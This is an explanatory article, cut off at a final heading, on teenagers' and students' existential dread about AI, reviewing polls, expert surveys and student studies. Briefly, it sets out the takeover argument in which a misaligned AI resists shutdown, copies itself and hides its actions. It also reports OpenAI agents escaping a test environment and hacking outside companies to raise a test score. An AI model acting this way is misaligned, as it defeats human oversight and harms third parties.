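# Existential dread about AI among teenagers and university students

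## What are young people afraid of when they fear AI?

Existential dread about artificial intelligence (AI), or AI dread, is persistent distress at the prospect that AI will kill humanity or permanently take control of the world away from people. Some teenagers and university students feel it. AI dread is narrower than disliking AI or worrying about work. A student who hates chatbots and expects to graduate into a bad job market may have none of it.

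The dread focuses on forecasts about AI, which use several specialized terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at nearly all of it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a world run by AI systems in which people can never take back control. Timelines are estimates of how soon AGI or superintelligence will arrive, so a person with "short timelines" expects one or both within a few years.

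P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. As Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who quote a figure mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. People also give different deadlines, and many give none. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, between 10% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called a godfather of AI, has said 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

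### Why anyone expects a catastrophe

The argument is roughly that AI companies are trying to build systems that can do AI research, and that a system that does it well can help design a better successor, which can help design a better one still. Progress may then speed up until the newest systems far outstrip the people supervising them. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system exactly the aims its makers intend. A very capable system with the wrong aims would have a reason to resist shutdown, since it could not pursue them once it was off. It might copy itself, hide its actions and gain access to weapons or infrastructure. People could die or lose control for good, even if the system bore them no malice. A company or country that sees the danger still finds it hard to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it.

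There is also a route that needs no disobedient machine, in which people use powerful AI to make biological or other weapons.

The argument that AI could improve itself until people lose control of it predates today's AI companies. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces it to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who built on I. J. Good's 1965 claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. Klainerman, a mathematician, does not believe the argument. He argues that present systems get better at objectives people set for them, and that improving components under human direction is far from a process that sustains its own improvement. He also asks how such optimisation could produce a new conceptual framework, such as the step from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. This is a serious objection to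 runaway self-improvement, but a weaker one to the premise that AI will soon do much of the work of AI research. In Pacing the Frontier (2026), an open letter, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating that research. The catastrophe would require more capable systems than today's, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to Axios, judged incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

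### Death, careers and pointlessness

Reporting on "AI anxiety" tends to mix three fears: that AI will kill everyone, that it will take one's career, and that it will make human skill and effort pointless. People who speak for the young mix them too. Beeban Kidron, a child safety campaigner in the British House of Lords, said in The Irish Times' *‘More harmful than helpful’* that young people "feel rubbed out". When she explained why, she mentioned vanishing jobs, machines taking over and a handful of people ruling the world in the same sentence.

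A recent example of the fear of death is a post by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He claimed that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post.

Young people describe job-loss anxiety, the worry that AI will remove their own career prospects, quite differently. Misha, a 24-year-old with a new master's degree in computing from Imperial College London, told the Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that junior software developers were "basically just micromanaging AI at this point". Soham, a 20-year-old engineering student in Chennai, feared for the tech workers in India's digital services sector, and neither he nor Misha mentioned dying.

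The fear of pointlessness can trouble people whose jobs are safe. Céleste Collet, a 21-year-old student at Sciences Po and Berkeley, had loved researching and structuring her own work. When she ran short of time on her thesis, she used a chatbot to help with both, and felt that it "killed the exercise". She still wrote the thesis herself, and no employer had turned her away. Grant Blashki, a doctor at the University of Melbourne, writes in *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (2026) that some people fear "being diminished" more than being replaced. The fear is acute in mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and Klainerman reports that many younger mathematicians now wonder whether a career in the subject makes sense. Klainerman considers such predictions as irresponsible as predictions that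 AGI will soon kill everyone, partly because they demoralise the young.

Different things would relieve each fear. A guaranteed job would comfort Misha but not a student who expects to be dead at thirty. Proof that superintelligence would be safe and kind should end the fear of extinction, but it could deepen the sense of pointlessness, because a machine that does everything better would leave people with little that needs doing. Only the fear of extinction or permanent disempowerment counts as AI dread. In a Gallup poll, 31% of Gen Z (people born from about 1997 to 2012) said AI makes them angry, but that anger may come from any of these fears or from something more mundane. Reporters chose whom to quote in the interviews above, so the interviews show that these fears exist but not how common each one is.

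### Belief, concern, distress and disorder

A student who says that AI might end humanity may simply believe it, putting the chance at 10%, say, without dwelling on it. She may be concerned, in that she thinks the problem deserves attention and wants governments to act. She may be distressed, so that the thought comes back when she does not want it, keeps her awake or disrupts her plans. Or she may have an anxiety disorder, which a clinician diagnoses when worry is excessive, lasting and hard to control, and interferes with daily life.

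None of these states guarantees the next. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That belief and his judgement about it don't show how much the risk distresses him. A person who thinks the danger is remote may still be unable to stop thinking about it.

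Clinicians also distinguish ordinary worry about AI from harmful distress. The patient who gave Blashki his title had a persistent sense of unease about AI, but no panic attacks and nothing Blashki would call clinical anxiety. Blashki considers this a common and reasonable response to fast change, and advises people to seek professional help if symptoms persist or cause distress. One of the eight kinds of worry he lists under AI anxiety is about AI systems taking over, and he wrote in February 2026 that an AI apocalypse was not an everyday concern for most people. Alvord, a psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise*, says some anxiety is useful because it motivates people, but too much is harmful because it paralyses them.

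Young people's beliefs about AI risk also differ in whether they come from considering the evidence or from general anxiety. A considered risk belief is one that a person can give reasons for and would change if the evidence changed. General anxiety is a tendency to worry about many subjects, and psychologists measure it without mentioning AI. A very anxious student and a well-read one may say the same thing about extinction, so it takes further questions to tell them apart.

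A poll question about one of these states does not measure the others. The poll behind The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) measured belief in a risk. The share of those believers who are distressed by it could be large or tiny. Many polls ask about AI, but few ask young people about extinction, and very few measure distress about it.

### What AI researchers expect

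The most quoted figure on whether experts share students' fear of AI comes from a survey conducted in autumn 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey had three versions of the question about extinction, and each respondent received at most one. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

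| Wording used by Grace and colleagues | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means exceed the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

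These numbers are rough. The median estimate for extinction through losing control of AI was higher than the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though the first is only one case of the second. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this sort of problem, citing a related study in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. They also report that only 15% of the people they contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included a further objection, that framing the question in this way promotes the idea of existential risk. Still, a large share of the AI researchers who responded in 2023 would not call the danger negligible.

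Researchers gave different answers when a survey didn't ask about extinction directly. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. Existential threat was not prominent among them, according to the team's summary in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The full study, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a few powerful voices, drawn to extreme promises and threats, dominate public debate. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% the reverse, and pointed out that they had answered before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, were available. The two surveys are compatible because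 believing a risk exists is different from being concerned about it. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still name disinformation when asked for a worry.

More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the probability at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030. If progress is rapid, and AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert's forecast is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These figures can't be compared with the 5% from 2023 to show a trend, because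 the death of a tenth of humanity is less severe than extinction, and a loss of control in which no one died would not count as a catastrophe here.

Timelines have moved more visibly. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that by 2047 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", thirteen years earlier than a similar group had said in 2022. When asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, they put the 50% date at 2116, a gap that again reflects the wording of the question more than the likely course of AI. One of their other forecasts has already failed. They expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

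In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or sooner. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Most of the 111 security practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect AGI-like systems much sooner, within a few years. A student who expects AGI before turning thirty therefore agrees with some informed people, though the expert panel's median date is later.

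In the newest survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap is only weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

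### The warnings that students grew up with

A student who started university at 18 in the autumn of 2026 was 14 or 15 when Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. Until then, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the idea of extinction by AI had circulated mainly among AI researchers and in the forums of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning and that funded much of the early work on AI risk. The idea has since also spread at universities through campus AI safety groups, which are student organisations that teach about the risks of advanced AI and help members start working on them.

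Also in 2023, hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, given how hard both companies were pursuing the technology. Okamoto's *Worried About AI?*, published the same year, compared "AI-nxiety" with eco-anxiety and suggested that sufferers might take comfort from governments that were acting on the risks, as the European Union was with its draft AI Act.

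The departures continued in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned amid disputes over safety. His colleague Jan Leike also left, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

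A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 listed signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote of "a real risk" that AI would develop beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that they were asking for the means to slow down if necessary. Fortune (2026) later reported more than 1,300 signatories.

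The statement is measured and does not mention extinction. It is hardly doom talk, which is any talk, whether serious, joking or despairing, that treats AI catastrophe as likely or near. Some of the personal comments beneath it come closer. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive.

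## How many young people expect AI to end humanity, and how many are distressed?

In October 2025, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said AI was likely to destroy humanity. Nobody knows how many of them were distressed about it. When pollsters ask how AI makes people feel, they don't ask whether extinction is the reason, so the evidence about distress is only indirect.

### Asking about extinction

The 45% comes from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), an online survey of 1,770 US adults that the polling company YouGov ran for Yahoo from October 23 to 27. Respondents rated how likely various predictions were to "come true at some point in the future". Among those under 30, 17% thought it "very likely" that "AI will destroy humanity" and 28% thought it "somewhat likely". Across all ages, 53% thought it likely. More respondents, 55% of under-30s and 63% of all adults, thought it likely that AI would become so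 intellectually advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore".

Because the phrase "at some point in the future" sets no deadline, someone who expects humanity to end in 2035 would give the same answer as someone who expects it to end in a thousand years, though only the first has reason to wonder whether a degree is worth finishing. YouGov also offered no "not sure" option for these predictions, but 13% of the same people chose that option when asked about AI's overall effect on humanity.

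Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. While 63% thought AI would probably become too intellectually advanced to control, 61% thought it would probably never surpass human intelligence, so at least about a quarter of the sample must have called both likely. Similarly, 53% thought AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. Among under-30s, the figures were 45% and 42%. Perhaps some people took "destroy" to mean something milder than killing everyone, or used "somewhat likely" for a chance well below 50%. Many of these answers look more like quick reactions than forecasts people act on.

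Other pollsters have asked American adults similar questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes one by Politico. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most recent figure. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) has the oldest figure and by far the largest sample.

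| Poll | Date and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023; 20,810 adults | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025; 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, in Jain | May 29 to June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
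| Politico, in Landymore | September 2026; over 2,000 adults | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds at least "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac University | Released September 30, 2026; adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Twice as many people expected AI to end humanity in the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll as in The Argument's poll the following summer. The Argument questioned only registered voters, but that can't explain the gap, because the figure among registered voters in the Yahoo/YouGov poll was also 53%. The difference in wording is a likelier cause. The Argument's phrase "go extinct" is hard to take loosely, whereas people also talk of social media or greed destroying humanity.

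The Politico and Quinnipiac figures are higher still, but they include people who don't expect a catastrophe. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket*, a Turkish news agency's account of the Politico poll, reports that about a third of respondents called the risk moderate, 20% seriously high and 17% almost certain. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, as many AI researchers do, could call it "moderate", so the 37% in the top two categories are a better estimate of how many Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and people can have that concern while thinking the threat remote. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents acting on their own.

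Mentioning AI probably also raises the numbers. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about the end of the human race without suggesting a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. More were concerned when YouGov named particular causes, including AI. This is illogical, because anyone who fears that AI will end the human race also fears that the human race will end. YouGov attributes it to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a specific story more probable than the general case that contains it. In a later YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, again with no mention of AI. AI researchers, too, seldom brought up extinction when University College London asked them an open question about their worries. A poll that names AI extinction therefore measures how many people share the fear once someone suggests it, and fewer would probably raise it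 themselves.

All five polls in the table are American, and none includes anyone under 18. In April 2026, King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the UK, along with 1,000 university students. It asked whether AI would improve their lives and their work, but people can doubt both without thinking about extinction.

### Asking about feelings

The best-known poll of young people's feelings about AI is Gallup's, conducted for the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, an education investor. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 online between February 24 and March 4, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. AI made 22% of them feel excited, down from 36% a year earlier, 18% hopeful, down from 27%, and 31% angry, up from 22%.

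Anxiety was more common than any of these feelings, at 42%, roughly the same as in 2025 (Boston 25 News, 2026). In the 2025 survey by the Walton Family Foundation, GSV Ventures and Gallup, which covered nearly 3,500 people aged 13 to 28, young people were already more likely to feel anxious about AI than excited. Over the following year, the main changes were that enthusiasm fell and anger grew.

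The 42% comes from a survey about generative AI, which Walton Family Foundation, GSV Ventures and Gallup (2026) defined for the study as technology that creates new content on request, "such as writing, brainstorming or creating images". That describes a chatbot that helps with an essay rather than a system that escapes human control, so the figure does not measure AI dread. According to Boston 25 News, the misgivings that respondents mentioned were about their ability to think and their professional opportunities.

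Differences within Gen Z also suggest that worry about work contributes more to anxiety about AI than fear of extinction does. The oldest members of the generation are the angriest, and Gallup's Zach Hrynowski thinks that shrinking prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the anger. *ai anxiety core*, from The Up and Up, a newsletter about Gen Z, notes that those aged 14 to 21 are less anxious about AI than those aged 22 and over. If fear of extinction caused most of the anxiety, one might expect the younger group to be at least as anxious, since a 15-year-old has more years to lose than a 27-year-old, who is much more likely to be looking for a job. This evidence is only suggestive, because people in their twenties may also have read more about catastrophic risk, and the younger group uses AI more often, which in Gallup's data is associated with feeling better about it.

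Gallup finished its interviews in early March 2026, months before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, AI workers published their open letter, and Jacob Coxon resigned. The survey therefore can't show whether those events frightened teenagers.

### Asking about concern in general

Larger and more regular polls measure whether people are worried about AI overall. Since 2021, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited, up from 39% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. This was the first majority Pew has found in that age group.

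This question also concerns "daily life", and work is a major concern. In the same survey, 73% of under-30s expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

A general poll can't distinguish a student who detests AI for its electricity use from one who thinks it will kill her. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how many unrelated complaints can contribute to a bad opinion of AI. It reports on interviews with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. The researchers asked about AI's likely impact on 13 areas of life over the next decade, and under-30s were more pessimistic than over-65s about all 13. The gap was widest on the environment, where 67% of under-30s and 35% of over-65s expected a negative impact, followed by household utility costs, at 53% and 25%. Young adults were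 also the most opposed to new data centres near their homes.

Asking people whether they are "concerned" doesn't distinguish between them very well either. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release with the same main title, 80% of 1,397 adults interviewed by telephone from March 19 to 23 were very or somewhat concerned about AI, as were 78% of the Gen Z adults. These figures suggest less alarm when compared with other worries. In Axios' *Youth poll*, for which the research firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 in the summer of 2026, 96% were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities, and 40% were "extremely" concerned. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, said of the young people in the poll that "they're kind of thumbs-down on everything". Yet 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as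 they had been a year earlier.

Many people may also answer questions about human survival based on their general opinion of AI. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 38% of adults were very concerned about AI, and in September that 38% were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The matching figures are consistent with this explanation, but they may be a coincidence, since the polls were six eventful months apart.

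### Are the young the most afraid?

Whether young people fear AI more than older people do depends on what pollsters ask and when, though reports about angry students and booed commencement speakers can give the impression that they do.

| Answer, with pollster and date | 18–29 | 30 to 44 or 49 | 45 or 50 to 64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will probably destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025) | 45% | 58% | 59% | 47% |
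| People will probably lose control of AI (Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025) | 55% | 64% | 68% | 61% |
| AI's effect on humanity will be mostly negative (Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025) | 42% | 44% | 55% | 46% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, 2025, in McClain and Park) | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June 2026, in McClain and Park) | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 47% | 42% | 40% | 30% |

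In October 2025, people aged 30 to 64 were clearly more likely than those under 30 to think that AI would destroy humanity. The difference between the under-30s and the over-65s is too small to be meaningful, because YouGov's formula gives a margin of error of about 7 points for a group of some 360 young adults. Sex made almost as much difference as age, with 58% of women and 48% of men thinking AI would probably destroy humanity.

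Surveys that ask general questions about AI give mixed results on whether young people are more worried than older people. Annenberg found that under-30s were the most negative about AI's impact on the country. In Pew's surveys, concern among under-30s was 20 points lower than among over-65s in 2024, but only 4 points lower in 2026. Quinnipiac found that concern barely varies from Gen Z to the baby boomers, though Gen Z is the most pessimistic about jobs, with 81% expecting fewer of them.

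The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that young people dislike AI more than their parents do but fear extinction less, because the results come from different times. The age breakdown on extinction is from October 2025, and most of the general results that show gloomy young adults are from 2026. In the October 2025 poll, under-30s were also the least negative group on general questions. Only 25% of them expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, against 39% of people aged 45 to 64. Young people may have been more relaxed about all aspects of AI at the time, and that may have changed since.

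In 2023, young Americans were more worried than older ones about extinction but less concerned about AI in general. YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, while Pew found less concern about AI in general among the young (42%) than the old (61%). YouGov's 2023 result may differ from the later Yahoo/YouGov result because the earlier question measured concern and the later one measured expectation. A 20-year-old may worry more about extinction than a 70-year-old who thinks it equally likely.

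The October 2025 age pattern may also be out of date because the political pattern has reversed since then. In that poll, 55% of Trump voters and 50% of Harris voters thought AI would probably destroy humanity. By September 2026, in the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of it. The questions differ, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds a similar shift in concern. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%. Opinion may have shifted between age groups too. The claim that young people are the most afraid of extinction was false in late 2025, at least in terms of what they expected, but it could be true now.

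### From belief to distress

Politico only asked Americans to rate the size of a risk, which doesn't show that most are "terrified", as Landymore's title says. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes slightly closer to measuring feeling, reporting that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people. But "harm" could mean anything from a car crash to extinction, and people who tell a pollster they worry may be only very mildly worried.

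No poll described here measures AI dread. The pollsters did not ask whether the thought of extinction had kept anyone awake, how often it came back, or whether it had made studying or seeing friends harder. Nor did they ask people who said AI made them anxious what they feared would happen. Annenberg did ask about mental health, and 53% of under-30s expected AI to affect it badly over the next ten years. But that is a forecast about AI's effects on society, and respondents might have been thinking of chatbot companions or lonely classmates.

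In early 2026, about 42% of young Americans told Gallup that AI made them anxious. Those with existential dread about AI would presumably have been among them. If so, 42% is a rough upper limit on the share with such dread, and the true share must have been far smaller, because the figure also includes everyone who was anxious about jobs, schoolwork or losing the ability to think.

The Argument's poll offers a hint of how many fewer people are distressed about AI than expect it to end humanity. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but 25% of voters thought so without naming AI as one of their two most important issues. That leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. In total, 6% of voters ranked AI that high, and the other 4% apparently had different reasons.

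Jain's title calls this not caring, which goes too far. Someone may be frightened of AI and still vote on the cost of rent, or may leave AI off the list because she thinks no politician can stop it. But if most of the people who expect extinction were seriously distressed about it, more than about one in fourteen of them would probably rank AI among their top two issues, so most of them probably aren't. The poll covered voters of all ages, and the proportion among students could well be higher. All of these figures are consistent with a rate of AI dread among young people of 1% or 2%, or several times that.

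## What do surveys of university students show, and do those who study AI fear it more?

Surveys find that many university students take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, but they don't measure how many dread it. Whether students who study AI fear it more depends on what they have studied and on what researchers count as fear. At Harvard, students who had taken an AI course were more likely to call the risk of extinction a global priority. In most studies, however, students who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI report less anxiety about it, though the questionnaire used is mainly about learning and jobs.

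### Extinction as a priority at Harvard

In a 2024 Harvard Undergraduate Association survey, about 40% of 273 undergraduates agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). In a 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, so there is no sign that Harvard students were unusually alarmed. Agreeing with the statement is a sign of concern rather than distress. Half of the Harvard students were worried about AI's effect on their job prospects.

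Students who had taken a course on AI agreed more often (p = 0.005). If course-takers and other students had the same views, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one survey in 200. The p-value doesn't show how big the gap was or what caused it. The course may have made the danger more credible, or students who already thought AI could end the world may have been more likely to enrol. Students with friends who work on AI might also both hear about its risks and take the course because of those friends. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to question the same students before and after the course, and compare them with students who wanted a place but didn't get one.

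Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience before and after a single evening event rather than a course. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, then discussed objections with Kestin and took questions. The audience estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people who answered both times, only 13 were students or postdoctoral researchers. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

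Hearing the case can therefore raise newcomers' estimates, at least for that evening, although some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to those of people who didn't. This is only weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference, because everyone had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and newcomers who do so are probably more worried than most.

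### P(doom) among engineering students

The largest set of students' own estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from the Colorado School of Mines, a small engineering university. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (Ovi, Fierro and Smith, 2025) reports on a survey about AI emailed to all the university's students in September 2024, with a prize draw for gift cards. The survey described P(doom) as "the probability of catastrophic outcomes (or 'doom') as a result of artificial intelligence" and invited students to enter a number from 0 to 100. Of the 862 responses kept, 664 included a number, and the mean was 46.7.

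The mean, about 47, is a poor summary because the answers fell into two groups. When Ovi and colleagues plotted the answers as a smooth curve, it had one peak near 21 and another near 61. They divided the students at 40, between the peaks, and found 44% in the lower group and 56% in the higher one.

The survey shows huge disagreement among students, but the evidence that they form two distinct camps is weaker than Ovi and colleagues suggest. They relied on a test of kurtosis, which can show that answers are spread more flatly than a bell curve, but answers scattered evenly between 0 and 100 would give the same result. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 28.0, close to the roughly 28.9 that perfectly even scattering would produce. Some students who typed 50 may also have meant only that they had no idea.

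Ovi and colleagues contrast the students' 46.7% with a 5% chance of human extinction from a 2022 survey of AI experts. The 5% is a median, which makes the gap look larger than it is. A mean would be a fairer comparison, and in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey it was 16.2%.

Even then, the two groups were judging different outcomes, because Ovi and colleagues deliberately softened the language away from extinction and left "catastrophic" undefined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people have no standard method for estimating P(doom). A student who imagined mass unemployment, or elections ruined by fake videos, could have typed 60 without expecting anyone to die. Misinformation was among the top three concerns about generative AI for 73% of students. The figures show that more than half of those who answered saw a substantial chance of something they would call a catastrophe, but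 they can't show that engineering students think extinction more likely than AI researchers do.

Those who answered may not be typical either. Ovi and colleagues call their sample representative with 98% confidence, but that calculation accounts only for random sampling error. Students chose whether to take part, and almost nine in ten did not. Of those who did, 198 skipped the optional question about P(doom), perhaps because they had no opinion.

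Students' P(doom) estimates did not vary significantly by department, even though the group that included computer science, electrical engineering and applied mathematics contained the most daily chatbot users. This is only a rough test of whether studying AI matters, because many electrical engineers never study it. Students who placed themselves higher on the social ladder gave lower estimates, which suggests that technical knowledge is not the only influence on them.

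### What computer science students worry about

The career worries of computer science students are easier to document. For *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 students at the University of Toronto, recruited through flyers and word of mouth, and interviewed 25 of them for 15 minutes each. The students' average agreement with "I am stressed or anxious about my future career prospects because of AI" was 4.54 on a scale from 1 to 7.

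That is slightly above the midpoint of 4. Twelve of the 28 students chose 4, and 11 chose a higher number. The study is too small to show how common such stress is among computer science students, and people worried about AI and jobs may have been more likely to volunteer.

The interviews are more useful for understanding students' reasons. Students thought AI was taking the junior developer jobs that new graduates used to get, and some pointed to layoffs at large technology companies. Two undergraduates feared graduating without an internship into a job market that already had too few openings. Two graduate students who planned to work in AI weren't confident about their prospects either, because the field might become overcrowded and employers might lay them off too. Six of the seven international students felt pressure to find work because they needed it for permanent residence in Canada.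 One said that without a job soon enough, "I might not be able to stay here".

Farooqi and colleagues do not report any fear of extinction among the students. The closest concern came from two students who were uneasy about AI being used to develop itself, which is the first step in the usual argument that humans could lose control of AI. The study lists this as an ethical concern, alongside surveillance and the environmental impact of data centres, and the two students may not have had a catastrophe in mind. But the interviews were 15-minute conversations about careers, so a student who dreaded extinction might not have mentioned it.

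Everyday worries also dominated a much larger YouGov survey of more than 1,200 Australian students, according to Times Higher Education's *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students* (2026). Their concerns included damage to their thinking, loss of privacy, unfair competition for grades and false accusations of cheating, and many saw AI as a threat to job security.

### Does knowing more about AI bring more fear?

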